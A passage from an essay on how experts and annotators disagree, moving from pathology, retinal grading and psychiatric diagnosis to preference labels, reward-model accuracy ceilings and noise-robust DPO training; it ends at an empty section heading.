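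One patient's later health can't easily show whether a diagnosis was right either. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish experts reviewed ten biopsies that local colleagues had failed to agree on. In all ten cases, doctors had later removed more tissue and found it benign, and the next mammogram was normal. These results don't show that a diagnosis of atypia would have been wrong, because atypia raises the risk of cancer without making it certain. A proper test would follow many women whose biopsies the panel and other pathologists classified differently, and compare how many in each group developed cancer.

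Pathologists can be much more consistent when they apply a numerical cutoff, even though the cutoff is also a convention. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) had pathologists score samples for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide who should receive immunotherapy. After training, they put the same sample on the same side of a 1% cutoff 95.9% of the time, and of a 50% cutoff 91.4% of the time. However, they had only two categories at each cutoff, and they scored the samples on two days instead of nine months apart, so some may have remembered their answers.

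The biopsy study included far more atypia than pathologists usually see. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, the panel would confirm an estimated 92.3% of all diagnoses in ordinary practice. For diagnoses of atypia, the panel would confirm only about 38%, and would consider 53.6% too severe and 8.6% not severe enough.

### Retinal images and adjudicated labels

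AI developers rely on this kind of expert consensus when they train and test medical systems. One of the best-studied examples is the grading of diabetic retinopathy, a condition in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade photographs of the eye on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The earliest signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that are easy to overlook.

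*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared majority voting with adjudication, in which experts discuss each disagreement until they reach a consensus. Three retina specialists first graded 1,813 images independently. Adjudication then changed the majority's grade on 113 of them (6%), and in 97 of those cases the new grade was more severe. The specialists finally graded 125 images as mild, 58 of which the majority vote had classed as healthy.

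If a microaneurysm is so faint that two of three specialists miss it, they outvote the one who saw it. In a discussion, that specialist can show the others where it is.

Three ophthalmologists, who are eye doctors without the specialists' extra training in the retina, graded the same images. Their majority vote differed from the adjudicated grade in 193 cases, and a retina specialist recorded a likely reason for each:

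| Reason | Share of differences |
|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 36% |
| Image artifact, such as dust on the lens, mistaken for disease or the reverse | 20% |
| Microaneurysm or hemorrhage | 16% |
| Extent of the damage | 13% |
| Other | 15% |

The two most common reasons for disagreement concern facts about the eye or the camera. Dust, for instance, leaves the same mark on many patients' photographs. But the specialists also found that the official definitions left some questions open, such as whether an image with many hemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. They agreed on more precise definitions, and many of their disagreements then disappeared.

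They also agreed on a convention for macular edema, a swelling in the center of the retina that they inferred from fatty deposits. Some had counted deposits within two disc diameters of the center (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), others only those within one. They adopted the one-diameter rule for these images, although the team had used the two-diameter rule for the images on which it tuned its AI system. In the same adjudication sessions, then, the specialists found lesions that people had missed and chose rules where they had been using different ones.

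The choice of labels also affected the AI's measured performance. Krause and colleagues measured the chance that a system ranks a diseased image above a healthy one. When they gave the system sharper images, its score for detecting at least mild disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated labels, but by only about 1% against the majority labels. This would be expected if the sharper images helped the system detect microaneurysms that the majority had missed, because those correct detections would count as mistakes under the majority labels.

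Majority labels can also make a system look better than it is. For detecting at least moderate disease, an older version scored 0.952 against the majority labels but 0.942 against the adjudicated ones. A preference dataset could mislead a developer in both ways if most annotators overlook the same flaw.

Adjudication takes a lot of experts' time, so Krause and colleagues used it for a set of images only 0.22% as large as their training set. They chose the system's settings using this set, and they credit it with a substantial improvement. But the improved system also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design, so their comparison doesn't show how much the adjudicated labels contributed.

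If adjudication mostly recovers facts, separate panels should reach the same answers. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three specialists adjudicate the same 499 images. Four panels worked remotely, and their agreement with the fifth, which met in person, ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.92 to 0.96. In peer review, by contrast, discussion hardly brought separate committees closer to agreement.

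High agreement between panels shows that the outcome didn't depend much on which specialists were on a panel. The agreement could still reflect a shared convention, because all the specialists used the same five-step scale.

### How developers label retinal images now

Researchers still use several reference standards. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh et al., 2025) evaluated an AI system that had screened more than 600,000 patients. Three ophthalmologists graded and adjudicated the disease in each of 4,537 randomly chosen images. The system found 97.0% of the cases that were severe or worse. But the analysis excluded images the ophthalmologists couldn't agree on, which were probably harder for the AI too.

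England's screening program uses arbitration instead of group discussion. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, describe the steps:

1. A primary grader reads every image.
2. A secondary grader, who can't see the first grade, reads all the images with signs of disease and 10% of those without.
3. If the two disagree, an arbitration grader looks at both grades and makes the final decision.

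Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight commercial AI systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in London, using these final grades as the truth (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, 2025). The systems found between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed a referral. If a primary grader overlooks the disease, there is a 90% chance that nobody else checks the image, in which case an AI system that spots the disease gets marked down for a false alarm. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that this favors the primary graders in comparisons with AI.

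Two studies from 2026 used fewer readings. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, set in Liberia, two optometrists graded each image and a senior specialist decided only when they disagreed, so a lesion that both optometrists missed would go uncorrected. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* used a single ophthalmologist's grades as the reference standard. Even if that ophthalmologist is excellent, one set of grades can't be used to measure how often a colleague would disagree. Accuracy figures from these studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies use the same five-step scale.

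### Diagnoses without a biopsy

For most psychiatric diagnoses, no physical test can settle a disagreement the way a biopsy can. Psychiatrists in the US rely on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which defines disorders mainly by lists of symptoms. Before the fifth edition appeared in 2013, its developers ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, at most two weeks apart.

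Agreement varied greatly between diagnoses. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. It was only 0.28 for major depressive disorder, a result that critics of the trials singled out, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*.

Competent clinicians can disagree partly because of how depression is defined. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or a loss of interest. Suppose two clinicians agree about eight of the symptoms but not about whether the patient has trouble concentrating. One counts five symptoms and diagnoses depression, while the other counts four and doesn't. Patients may also feel different on the second day or describe themselves differently to another interviewer, so the 0.28 reflects both disagreement between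 clinicians and changes in the patient.

PTSD may be easier to agree on partly because the diagnosis requires a traumatic event, which gives clinicians something definite to ask about. In *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale* (2025), 87 people had the same structured interview twice. The result was the same both times for 76 of them (kappa = 0.70).

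If two clinicians met to resolve a disagreement about a case of depression, they might discover that one had misheard the patient, but not that five symptoms is the true minimum, because the manual's authors chose that number and can change it. For the third and fourth editions, they used field trial results to revise the criteria before publication.

Revising criteria until clinicians agree can make a diagnosis reliable without making it more useful. If the manual defined depression as sleeping less than six hours a night, clinicians would agree closely, but the diagnosis would cover many people who aren't depressed and miss many who are. As with atypia, a boundary is better if it predicts something else, such as how patients fare or which treatment helps them.

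### Psychiatrists rating AI responses

No manual defines a good chatbot reply to someone in distress. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether psychiatrists would still agree on which replies were good. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or an eating disorder, and collected 360 responses from four AI models. Three psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. They had detailed descriptions of each score and had practiced together for 90 minutes.

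Agreement was poor on all eight scales. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and it was 0.269 for all the ratings together. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.53.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Expert A mostly gave scores from 3 to 5. In interviews, Expert C said a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

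Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so Jafari and colleagues could not measure self-agreement. But giving the same score 332 times does not happen by accident, so on this scale, at least, Expert C was consistently applying a rule that Expert A didn't share.

A standard preference task would have hidden this conflict. In about 85% of random pairs (0.922²), Expert C would have rated both responses a 2 on boundaries. Expert C would still have had to pick a winner, and the labels would not have shown that this psychiatrist found nearly all the responses inadequate.

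Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement more generally to three clinical frameworks. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. The researchers conclude that the disagreement is principled and that averaging the ratings produces a compromise view that none of the experts holds.

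The evidence for this is stronger for boundaries than for the other scales. Because there was only one psychiatrist per framework, the study can't separate the effect of a framework from the effect of a psychiatrist's strict or lenient personality. The interviews also came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have found principles to fit scores they had already given, as some federal judges may have done with their sentences.

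The paper's account of Expert C also depends on whether a high harm rating means more danger or less. Expert C gave the highest harm ratings, with averages above 4.7, and the paper takes this to mean that Expert C saw the most danger. But it also describes 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that Expert C saw the least danger.

Jafari and colleagues also report that disagreement was greatest for the highest-stakes responses. Ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The gap is probably real, but it is small on a five-point scale.

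Some of the disagreement may have come from missing information about the user. Expert B pointed out that the same response could help one patient and harm another, and that each rater has to imagine who is receiving it. Two psychiatrists with the same framework could give different scores if one pictured a lonely teenager and the other an adult who already had a therapist. A fuller description of the user might bring their ratings closer.

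The researchers doubt that adjudication would help, since one expert would have to give up a clinical philosophy. But they didn't try it, and 90 minutes of practice is much less than the retina specialists' discussion of every disputed image. Those specialists also started with different rules for macular edema and still agreed on one. The psychiatrists could presumably do the same for disclaimers. Their agreement would be a convention, as Jafari and colleagues suggest, and a more consequential one, because it would determine how a chatbot responds to people in a crisis.

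A developer could instead split the question about boundaries in two. The first question is whether a response reminds the user that it comes from an AI. Any reader can check this, so the labels should be very reliable. The second is whether every response needs such a reminder. Research could answer part of this by measuring whether reminders lead more people to seek professional help or drive them away. If reminders help some users and drive others away, psychiatrists who agree on all the findings may still disagree about which effect matters more.

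## How accurate preference labels and reward models can be

Developers usually have no independent way to check whether a preference label is correct, so they test a reward model by how often it picks the same response as people do. A score as low as 70% may be close to the best possible, depending on what the model is supposed to match.

Suppose that in the promotion example, 60% of a large population prefers the plan and 40% prefers the sympathetic response. If the target is a new person's label, a model that picks the same response for everyone can be right at most 60% of the time. If the target is the majority view, a model that picks the plan is right. If the target is one user's own preference, the maximum accuracy depends on how consistently that user chooses. Someone who always wants sympathy is perfectly predictable, even though most people disagree with them.

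### The ceiling for two-way choices

Let m be the share of the population that chooses the more popular of two responses. A model that doesn't know who is choosing does best by picking the popular response, and it then matches a new label with probability m. Two annotators agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other one:

agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

Solving this for m gives:

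m = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree 70% of the time and every pair of responses divides people to the same degree, annotators split about 82 to 18 on each pair. The best possible model then matches about 82% of new labels.

But two annotators would also agree 70% of the time if annotators were unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 60%, because the two would agree on all of the first group and half of the second. The best model would then score 70% too, because it could match only half the labels on the evenly split pairs.

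If a is the average agreement between annotators, the best shared predictor of one new label scores between these two extremes, a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The lower limit holds because m, the share of annotators who choose the majority label on a pair, is never smaller than m² + (1 − m)², the agreement on that pair. The upper limit holds because the square-root curve bends downwards, so for a given a, a mix of lopsided and close pairs gives a lower average score than pairs that all have the same split.

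A majority vote of three annotators is steadier than one label, so a model can match it more often:

| Agreement between annotators | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest ceiling against one label | Highest ceiling against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% | 81.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% | 96.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% | 99.2% |

Under the noise reading, every pair has a correct answer. If all annotators are equally accurate on every pair, the third column also shows how often a single annotator is right. *When Annotators Disagree* uses this link between agreement and error rates to make learning algorithms more robust to wrong labels.

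### A lower limit mistaken for an upper one

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preference labels for 5,651 pairs of long, AI-written research reports. Three experts judged each pair, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues call this a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their best model scored 65.68%, and they attribute most of its remaining errors to ambiguous pairs rather than to the model's limitations.

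However, 71.4% is the lowest the ceiling could be. Against one expert's label, it could be as high as 82.7%. The test set used the majority vote of three experts, which raises the upper end to 92.1%. The model was therefore between 6 and 26 points below its ceiling, and we can't tell from the agreement figure how much of that gap comes from the model.

Both extremes are unlikely. The ceiling would be 71.4% only if experts were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. It would be 92.1% only if all pairs were equally contested, but kappa ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law. If the differences in quality and the experts' individual deviations from them both follow bell curves, the ceiling is about 79% when scored against one label and 85% when scored against the majority of three.

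More experts per pair would narrow the range. A fourth label, for example, would show how often experts split two to two. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, but with three two-way labels this rate can be calculated from how often two experts agree, so it adds no information.

Developers can also get the ceiling wrong by using the same labels twice. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers judged each pair of AI-generated graphics. The paper gives a ceiling of 74.1%, which it describes as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But its formula divides the number of designers in the majority by five, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority they are compared with. If all five designers flipped coins, the formula would give about 69% on average. An average of 74.1% means that two designers agreed, on average, on only 54% to 61% of the pairs of graphics.

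A model can also beat 74.1% even if the data contains no errors, because it can predict the majority's choice every time, while each designer is sometimes in the minority. *TASTE* acknowledges this but still treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids the double counting by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to set the ceiling and the other's to test the model. If the model still scores above the ceiling, the paper treats this as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the two scores aren't comparable. It doesn't conclude that the model is better than people.

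### One person's preference as the target

The formula also applies to a model that is told whose label to predict. Here m is how often a person would make their usual choice if they judged the same pair many times, and self-agreement replaces agreement between annotators. If self-agreement is 80%, even a model that always predicts the person's usual choice would match their next label only 80% to 88.7% of the time, because the person sometimes departs from that choice.

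The gap between how often annotators agree with each other and how often they repeat their own choices doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would gain by personalizing predictions. Suppose all annotators lean towards the same one of two responses, some firmly and others only slightly. Those who lean firmly repeat their choices more reliably, so annotators differ in a stable way, but the best guess for each of them is still the same response. Personalizing improves accuracy only when annotators' usual choices differ.

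### How noisy labels can reveal the majority view

If the target is the majority view, a model can in principle reach 100% accuracy, however much people disagree. By Condorcet's argument, if 60% of people prefer one response, the majority of 101 independent labels will favor it about 98% of the time.

A reward model learns from many pairs at once, so a developer doesn't need 101 labels for each one. Suppose 10,000 pairs each have one label and differ only in whether the response gives practical steps. If 60% of the labels favor the steps, the margin of error is about one percentage point. The model can learn the majority's preference for practical steps almost exactly, although it will still match only 60% of new labels. Combining pairs doesn't help with details that appear in only one pair, such as a wrong date.

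Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found that a group's majority labels were more stable over time than its members' individual labels. They had 22 bilingual annotators judge whether 96 short texts were hateful, then judge the same texts again two to eight weeks later. Individuals gave the same label 74.5% of the time, while the majority vote stayed the same on 88.4% of the texts.

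However, the group's majority matched the dataset's original labels on only 71.7% of the texts. A group's majority can be steady and still differ from another group's.

### Agreement in preference datasets

Annotators agreed only moderately in early preference datasets. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Agreement was 77.3% among a second group of labelers, who produced no training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported that researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time.

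OpenAI also tested how well reward models predicted the choices of its training labelers. The models were right 72.4% of the time for labelers whose other choices they had learned from, and 69.6% for labelers who were new to them. The ceiling on their accuracy could have been as high as 83.6%, so they may have had room to improve even though labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

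More recent figures vary. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 prompts with ties allowed, above the 60–75% it uses for comparison. The 71.4% for research reports is lower partly because Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept pairs that were hard to separate. Because agreement depends on how developers choose the pairs, these figures don't show whether annotators' consistency has changed since 2022.

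Agreement also depends on the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators checked whether a response broke one specific rule and agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. This is much higher than most figures for overall preference, as one would expect from the research on faces. But these figures don't measure whether the annotators would agree on which rules matter most.

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas could call a tie. They gave the same answer only 44.0% of the time, but they chose opposite ideas only 10.0% of the time. In the other 46%, one person had a preference and the other called it a tie. If they had been forced to choose and had flipped a coin whenever they wanted to call a tie, they would have agreed at most 67% of the time, and most of the disagreement would have come from people with no preference.

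Language models agreed with people in 64% to 65% of comparisons, more often than people agreed with each other. The models aren't necessarily better judges, because a model that always gives the most common answer will agree with individuals at least as often as they agree with each other. The rate of agreement between people is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 30% to 58%.

### Current reward-model scores

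*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on comparisons from an arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It left out ties. The last column applies the ceiling formula in reverse to show the minimum rate at which two voters would have to agree for the better reward model to reach its score.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model | Minimum agreement between voters |
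|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% | 78% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% | 62% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% | 61% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% | 59% |

On generic prompts, the public model scored almost 15 points below the proprietary one on the same pairs, so disagreement between voters can't explain the public model's low score. The test doesn't include several votes on the same pair, so it's unknown how close the proprietary model is to the highest score that disagreement allows. The proprietary model scored higher in math, which is consistent with the idea that math answers can be right or wrong, although the sample is small.

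Scores also depend on which pairs a benchmark contains. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses harder data than the first version, so models score about 20 points lower on it. A reward model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree on the same pairs.

Reward models can be more accurate when they judge whether something worked than when they judge overall preferences. In *OSReward* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate computers, the best model gave the right yes-or-no verdict 89.7% of the time. *OSReward* describes about 90% as a common minimum for use in training. A developer who applied that minimum to overall preferences might reject a model that was already as accurate as annotator disagreement allows.

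### How often annotators repeat their choices

Studies of self-agreement are rare. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported it. More than half were about machine translation, and many had annotators repeat items in the same session, so they could easily remember their first answers.

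*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports one of the few measurements of self-agreement on preference labels. In its three-day retest, self-agreement was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones. The 73.9% figure comes from only 46 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The changed labels included switches to "about the same" as well as reversals.

Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested reward models only on strong ones, which made up 291 of the 821 usable judgments. Their model scored 72.8% on people it hadn't learned from, compared with an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. A model that copied each person's second answer would score 73.9%, but this isn't the upper limit, because a model that knew the person's usual preferences could do better, perhaps up to 85%. The test doesn't show how well the researchers'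 model would predict slight preferences.

In a larger experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four tasks, then repeat them two weeks later:

| Task | Number of options | Agreement between people | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
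| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All tasks | | 66.7% | 74.2% |

These rates are probably lower than usual because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In the two tasks with two options, the formula puts the persistent share at only 18% to 19%, so most of the disagreement came from annotators being inconsistent with themselves.

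The two kinds of agreement differed most when people judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task often considered objective. People apparently have stable habits in how strictly they read, as the explanations collected by Chen and colleagues also suggest. Stable disagreement can therefore be common even in tasks that have little to do with values.

The researchers hoped to use the two rates to sort individual items. Low agreement between people but high self-agreement would indicate different perspectives, while low rates of both would indicate ambiguity. To test this, two experts classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications didn't match the agreement rates, but the experts also disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so the mismatch could be due to either the sorting method or the experts' classifications.

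An average can also obscure large differences between annotators. In the hate-speech study, self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Someone flipping a coin would repeat about half of their labels, so the annotator at 20.0% must have systematically reversed most of theirs. Perhaps they mixed up the answer options, which the researchers had shuffled. Without this annotator, average self-agreement would rise from 74.5% to about 77%.

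### Correcting test scores for inconsistency

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeated labels to correct the scores of classifiers, models that sort items into categories. They compare a classifier's prediction with each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they judged the item many times. The method has four steps:

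1. Group items by how evenly annotators split on them, and measure how often people contradict themselves in each group.
2. Convert this self-disagreement rate, r, into a flip rate, the chance that a label differs from the person's primary label: flip rate = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.
3. Remove the expected flips from the observed split: corrected share = (observed share − flip rate)/(1 − 2 × flip rate).
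4. Draw new test labels from the corrected split and score the classifier against them.

For example, suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. In that group, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. The corrected split is about 65 to 35, more lopsided than the original because random flips push any split towards 50/50.

The conversion assumes that everyone in the group is equally inconsistent. At the other extreme, 58% of annotators might choose at random while each of the others always gives the same answer when asked again. Self-disagreement would still be 29.1%, but the consistent annotators would split 74 to 26.

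Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million online comments, using more than 100,000 repeated labels. They measured the chance that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one. A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label scores a perfect 1.0 against majority labels, but only 0.697 against individual labels. The correction raises this to 0.734, so the large drop comes from changing the target from the majority view to each person's view.

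A real classifier's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. On the pluralist reading, the lower score better indicates how many people will object to the classifier's decisions. On the noise reading, the majority label is closer to the truth, so the minority's labels shouldn't count against the classifier, even if those annotators would give the same labels again.

For comparison, a perfect majority predictor scored 99.7% after the correction on identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, and 91.1% on recognizing objects in images. The change of target matters most on tasks with the most disagreement, such as judging whether news articles are credible, on which the same predictor scored only 62.6%.

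The researchers checked their method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labeled the same comment at least three times. They treated that person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction moved accuracy 27.4% of the way towards the score based on these primary labels.

The result also depends on how one estimates the flip rate. When a dataset has no repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues infer the rate from patterns across annotators. On the toxic comments, this method gave a result of 0.806 instead of 0.734.

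The method also assumes that each person has a primary label, but Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that it is common for people to have no view on a question. Someone with no view might choose each option half the time. Their flip rate would then be 50%, and the correction would divide by zero.

### Ranking models with a small panel

Differences between annotators can also make it impossible to tell which model is best. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, three annotators rated eight models' emojis for 290 sentences. Differences between the models explained only 0.7% of the variation in ratings, while differences in the annotators' strictness explained 22.1%. Dropping one annotator changed which model ranked first in two out of three cases.

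The usual statistical test hides this problem because it treats the three annotators as the only people who matter and checks whether the result would hold for other sentences. By that test, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant, but none were significant when the researchers treated the annotators as a sample of possible annotators.

The reliability of a ranking follows a formula like the one for averaging judges:

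reliability = S / (S + T/r + U/n + V/(n × r))

In this formula, r is the number of annotators and n is the number of items. S is the variance between models, T is the variance from annotators' different reactions to particular models, U is the variance from models doing better on some items than others, and V is the remaining variance. Adding items reduces the effect of U and V, but only adding annotators reduces the effect of T. With three annotators, no number of items would raise the reliability to 0.8.

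The paper estimates that 27 annotators would be enough. That may be optimistic, because the models' average scores differed less than one would expect from the annotators' different reactions alone. The models may have been equally good, in which case no panel could rank them reliably.

Side-by-side comparisons would remove differences in strictness but not T. Models that used more emojis tended to get higher ratings, but one annotator had a strong taste for emojis, another had a weak one and the third had none. A panel with a different mix of tastes could prefer a different model, even if every annotator were perfectly consistent. Bigger differences between models would be easier to detect, so these numbers apply to closely matched models.

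### Using figures from other fields

Reliability figures from wine judging, peer review and medicine can't serve as error rates for preference labels, because reliability varies widely even within one kind of work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labeling studies and found an average alpha of 0.61 in the seven with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven.

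Comparing agreement figures directly is also misleading when they use different scales. The average correlation of 0.34 between journal reviewers sounds much lower than the 71.4% agreement on research reports. But if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.34 means that two reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time. That is still about ten percentage points below the agreement among experts who compared research reports, though they judged different material.

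The persistent share of disagreement is 18% to 30% for the pathologists' four diagnoses, about 26% for choices between faces and 29% for hate speech. These tasks have little in common, so preference labels may well contain a similar mixture of passing and stable disagreement. But the similarity could be a coincidence, and the share would differ for pairs that divide people more sharply.

A developer also can't estimate the persistent share of disagreement by combining figures from different preference datasets. Self-agreement in the three-day retest was 68.0% overall, while agreement between the experts on research reports was 71.4%. Together, these figures would mean that people agree with others more than with themselves, which would make the persistent share negative. The developer needs to measure self-agreement and agreement between annotators on the same pairs, with the same kind of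 annotators.

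## How each reading changes the way a model is trained

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for handling each pair of responses once a developer has measured how often annotators disagree with each other and with themselves. If many annotators have no preference, the developer should gather more information or avoid picking a winner. If most have a preference but persistently disagree, the model should adapt to the user. Otherwise the developer should treat the disagreement as noise.

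In the simulations, "many" and "persistently" both meant values above 0.15. A developer has to choose these cutoffs by deciding which mistakes matter most. The rule also treats each pair in only one way, although some annotators may have firm tastes, others may have none, and a few may have misread the responses.

### Correcting for wrong labels

On the noise reading, a developer can buy more labels. With money for 30,000, is it better to label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times? A result from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, helps here. They assume that every label has the same chance, ε, of naming the wrong response, and call ε the flip rate. With n labeled pairs, they prove an upper limit on how far their trained model falls short of the best one. The limit is proportional to:

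1 / ((1 − 2ε) × √n)

Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time, and error is measured by 1/((2p − 1)√n), where p is the share of correct labels and n is the number of pairs. Single labels on 30,000 pairs give 0.0144. A majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, so three labels on each of 10,000 pairs give 0.0176. Single labels are better by this measure because the model averages over many pairs anyway, but they hide all disagreement between annotators.

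Filtering is another option. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), researchers removed 15% of their samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better output. In *PADMÉ* (2026), filters removed 46 of 150 pairs and tended to pick those on which annotators had split. Annotators had not been significantly less confident about the removed pairs, so some of the splits may have been firm disagreements. (The samples were too small to detect a modest difference in confidence.)

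*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reverses labels. Its method keeps labels that match the rankings of two reward models and reverses those that don't. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones, which suggests that many of the original labels were mistakes. But if these people shared the majority's tastes, they would also have approved of reversing a minority's labels.

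Chowdhury and colleagues leave the labels alone and change the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the chat model on preference labels without a separate reward model. For a label that favors A over B, the DPO loss is:

L(A over B) = −log σ(β × h)

Here h is how much training has raised the log-odds of the model giving A rather than B, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. The noise-robust version is:

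robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(chosen over rejected) − ε × L(rejected over chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose A is better and ε is 0.2. The label is correct 80% of the time and contributes (0.8 × L(A over B) − 0.2 × L(B over A))/0.6. The other 20% of the time, the label is wrong and contributes the same expression with A and B swapped. In the weighted average, the L(B over A) terms cancel, leaving L(A over B). On average, the model learns what it would have learned from perfect labels.

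The method needs a value for ε below 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the developer knows this value. In practice, they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out data. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. *PORT* (2026) instead cites estimates that 20% to 40% of labels in common preference datasets are wrong.

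### When the "errors" are a minority's view

The robust loss can't distinguish a mistake from a sincere minority preference. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer the plan for the user who lost the promotion, and 20% always prefer sympathy. With ε set to 0.2, the loss treats all of the minority's labels as errors and trains the model as if everyone wanted the plan, since (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 1.

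An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds a fraction of the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it. This pulls the result towards an even split:

| Actual vote for the plan | Vote that ordinary DPO fits | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.2 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 100% |

With a 90% vote, the robust formula gives 117%. No probability can be that high, so training would keep widening the gap between the responses until something else stopped it.

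But even ordinary DPO can nearly eliminate the minority's answer. Suppose the model starts equally likely to give either response, and β is 0.1, a common setting. After a 60/40 vote, the best fit multiplies the odds of the plan by 1.5^(1/β), or about 58, so the model gives the plan 98.3% of the time. Robust DPO raises this to 99.9%. Most of the harm to the minority therefore comes from training one model to favor the winner, and the noise correction adds little.

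A minority's labels also follow a pattern, but the robust loss assumes random flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed some labels at random and others according to response length, which created a bias towards short answers. With at least 20% of labels reversed by length, Dr. DPO, another noise-correcting method, did worse than ordinary DPO. A minority with a consistent preference for short answers would produce similar labels.

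### Pooled comparisons as an election

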